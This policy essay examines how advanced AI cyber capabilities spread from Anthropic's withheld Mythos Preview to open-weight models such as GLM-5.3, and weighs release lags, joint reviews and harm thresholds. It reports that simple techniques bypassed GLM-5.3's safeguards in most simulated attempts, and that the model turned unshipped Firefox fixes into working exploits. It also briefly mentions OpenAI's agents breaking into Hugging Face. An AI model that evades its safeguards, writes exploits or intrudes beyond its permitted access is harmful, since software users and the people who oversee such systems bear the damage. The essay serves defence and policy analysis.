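Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, expecting that other models would eventually match it. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic's limited release had kept that kind of cyber ability scarce for about five months. Z.ai has published GLM-5.3's weights, so Anthropic can't make that ability scarce again.

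A lag of this size is a problem for both rules. Suppose open models trail the frontier by six months, and the length of tasks AI can handle still doubles every four months. The best open model then handles tasks about a third as long as the frontier model can, while a service under the one-year lag rule handles tasks an eighth as long. The rival would be accepting a service that does less than a model it can download. Even if open models trailed by eight months, the best one would handle tasks twice as long as the service could. Under the fixed threshold, with open models six months behind, the best one would handle tasks about 23 times as long as the service could after two years.

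The leader could make its offer more attractive by shortening the lag to three months, but it would then release each dangerous ability before anyone else would have published it. A lag long enough to be safe would offer the rival little. Filters reduce this problem, since a monitored service can offer recent general ability without helping users hack. A served model also suits users who have no chips of their own. But many won't need a data centre for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

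Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models had already settled the question. That was premature, since in July CAISI still judged GLM-5.2, then the best open model for hacking, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But Uren was right that open models are catching up, so withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities. The value of that delay depends on how people use it, and even a few months can help. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and some of the repairs reached users before GLM-5.3 did.

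The leader can perhaps lengthen the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, suggests that the gap might widen to nine months because Washington has restricted access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month estimate is based on only a few weeks of news, but if it is right, the lag is partly a result of policy. Jamison expects such gains to fade because he thinks export restrictions work only "for a while".

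Having more compute gives the leader a longer-lasting advantage. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If both countries had the same model tomorrow, American users could run about seven times as many copies. That matters for large-scale work, but it doesn't help much against a criminal who needs only one attack.

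### A line that moves by agreement

If the line has to move anyway, the leader and its rival might agree in advance on how it moves. The simplest way is joint review, in which officials from both countries would meet at set intervals to decide which withheld capabilities to release and which new ones to withhold. This would fit Yuyuan Tantian's demand that both sides draw the line together. But a frontier that doubles every four months would grow eightfold between annual meetings and nearly threefold between half-yearly ones. Quarterly meetings would be better, though diplomats rarely work that fast.

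The meetings would also need a rule for disagreement. If restrictions continue until both sides agree to lift them, the leader can keep them in place indefinitely, and if they lapse unless both sides renew them, the rival can end them by refusing. The rival would also have to disclose what its own unreleased models can do, accept that some of them belong on the list, and keep attending when it was losing the argument. Trump and Xi's Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military operations avoided most of these problems because a limit on use doesn't go out of date when the models improve. But neither country can see whether the other is complying.

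Another proposal is to release a capability once defences against it are in place. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic used it that way with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. So at least one Chinese developer accepts the principle, though two weeks is short.

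The hard part is deciding when defences are ready. After a flaw is found, someone has to write and publish a fix, and users have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that attackers can use the time before users install a published fix. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

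Suppose, using made-up numbers, that defenders need three months with the withheld model to find the flaws, software companies need a month to repair them, and users need two months to install the repairs. If open models trail by six months, the defenders finish just in time. If they trail by four, attackers have two months to exploit the flaws while users are still installing the repairs. Some users will never install them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release likewise says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But the article also reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

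This proposal depends on China's cooperation. Chinese developers would have to hold back their own models until the defences were ready, because a single release would end the preparation period for everyone. China would also have to name the banks, hospitals and software companies that should get early access, and the leader would have to grant it. Otherwise Chinese officials would see the preparation period as months in which Americans had a weapon and China had no defence, which was their complaint about Mythos. For biology, the proposal may amount to permanent refusal, since vaccine stockpiles and detection networks take years to build and open models are only months behind the frontier.

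Thresholds based on tested harm would tie the line to what a model can do. For instance, the two governments could agree to withhold any model that can run its own code on more than a quarter of a set of unseen, up-to-date targets. Such a rule doesn't depend on estimates of the trend. The testers can replace the targets as defences improve, though they would have to do so often, given how quickly Mythos Preview used up AISI's tasks.

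The leader can do some of this testing alone. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and they report no help from Beijing. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Closed Chinese models would be harder to test, and unreleased ones impossible without cooperation. The rival would also have to believe the results. Chinese officials already accuse other countries of publishing misleading tests, and a six-month disagreement over one DeepSeek model shows how far two sets of tests can diverge. As a remedy, each country could write half the questions, keep them secret, and run the whole set on both countries' models. Both would have to hand over models or let the other side's testers in before release, which neither has offered to do. Even Washington's voluntary framework for reviewing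 frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones.

A leader could set the line without needing agreement by withholding only capabilities beyond those of the best model anyone can download. The line would then move with each open release, and the leader would lose little as long as its testers were accurate. But this rule would let the least careful developer in the world set the line for everyone. The line would also stop moving if China adopted the tiered release that Yuyuan Tantian proposed and kept its strongest models at home, because outsiders could no longer download them for comparison.
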